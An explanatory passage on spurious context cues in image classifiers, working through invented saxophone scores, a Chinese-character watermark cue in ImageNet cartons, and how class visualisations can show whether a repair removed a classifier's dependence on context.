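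A classifier's accuracy can also fall in some groups of photographs without the classifier depending more on context. In the next example, the instrument always adds 3 points. A player adds 2 points if present and subtracts 2 if missing, and a stage does the same. The classifier answers "saxophone" if the total is above zero.

| Saxophone photograph (invented scores) | Before | After removing the effect of the stage |
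|---|---|---|
| Player and stage | 7 | 5 |
| Player, no stage | 3 | 5 |
| Stage, no player | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | −1 | 1 |

The worst group's score improves from −1 to 1. The score for an unplayed saxophone on a stage drops from 3 to 1, so a poor view of the instrument is now more likely to cause a mistake, even though the player counts for no more than before. Alavi proves a similar result for his linear model, in which covering more of the misleading context never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower accuracy in individual groups. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues measure dependence on context by how far accuracy falls in such groups, so their measure can't fully separate the two explanations.

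They also found a misleading cue in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When the researchers put a similar watermark on all the test photographs, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. For a ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs, which are meant to reduce dependence on texture, accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points. The 12-point difference is only six photographs, because each class has 50 test photographs, so it is weak evidence that the restyled training replaced one dependence with another. Across all classes, the watermark lowered the second network's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the first.

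The watermark is an example of context that nobody thought to label. Li and colleagues' remedy needs no labels for individual photographs, but it needs a list of the kinds of context to remove. They cite theoretical work showing that no method can remove misleading cues without some assumption about what those cues are.

A player's influence may also be harder to remove than a stage's. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that, on UrbanCars, its corrections worked slightly better for backgrounds than for objects beside the car, and suggests that this is because such objects interact more with nearby parts of the image. A player touches the saxophone and covers some of it, so the effect could be stronger for players.

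### Visualising the class before and after a repair

A class visualisation can suggest which context to label. If a player appears in the image for "saxophone", researchers can test the effect of players in real photographs, as described earlier, before they pay anyone to sort the training set. Neuhaus and colleagues similarly used generated pictures to choose components for their repair.

After the repair, researchers can generate the image again with the same starting noise, image prior and number of steps. A weaker player would be consistent with a successful repair, but would not prove that the classifier has stopped depending on the player. In the simple model of cues, the player's strength in the image is proportional to the weight the classifier gives it. Adding 1,000 photographs of unplayed saxophones reduces that weight from 3.1 to 1.3, which lowers the player's strength from 32%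 to about 14% of the saxophone's. At 14%, an image prior could easily hide the player completely while the classifier still used it.

With SpuFix, a picture made by gradient ascent could be even more misleading. Once the component's contribution is above zero, drawing more of the player no longer raises the repaired score. The player might therefore look faint or disappear, even though the unplayed saxophone in the shop window would have the same score as before the repair.

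The most useful details in the second picture may be the new ones. If the player fades and a microphone or a stage curtain becomes clearer, the classifier may now depend on those instead, and researchers should test them next.
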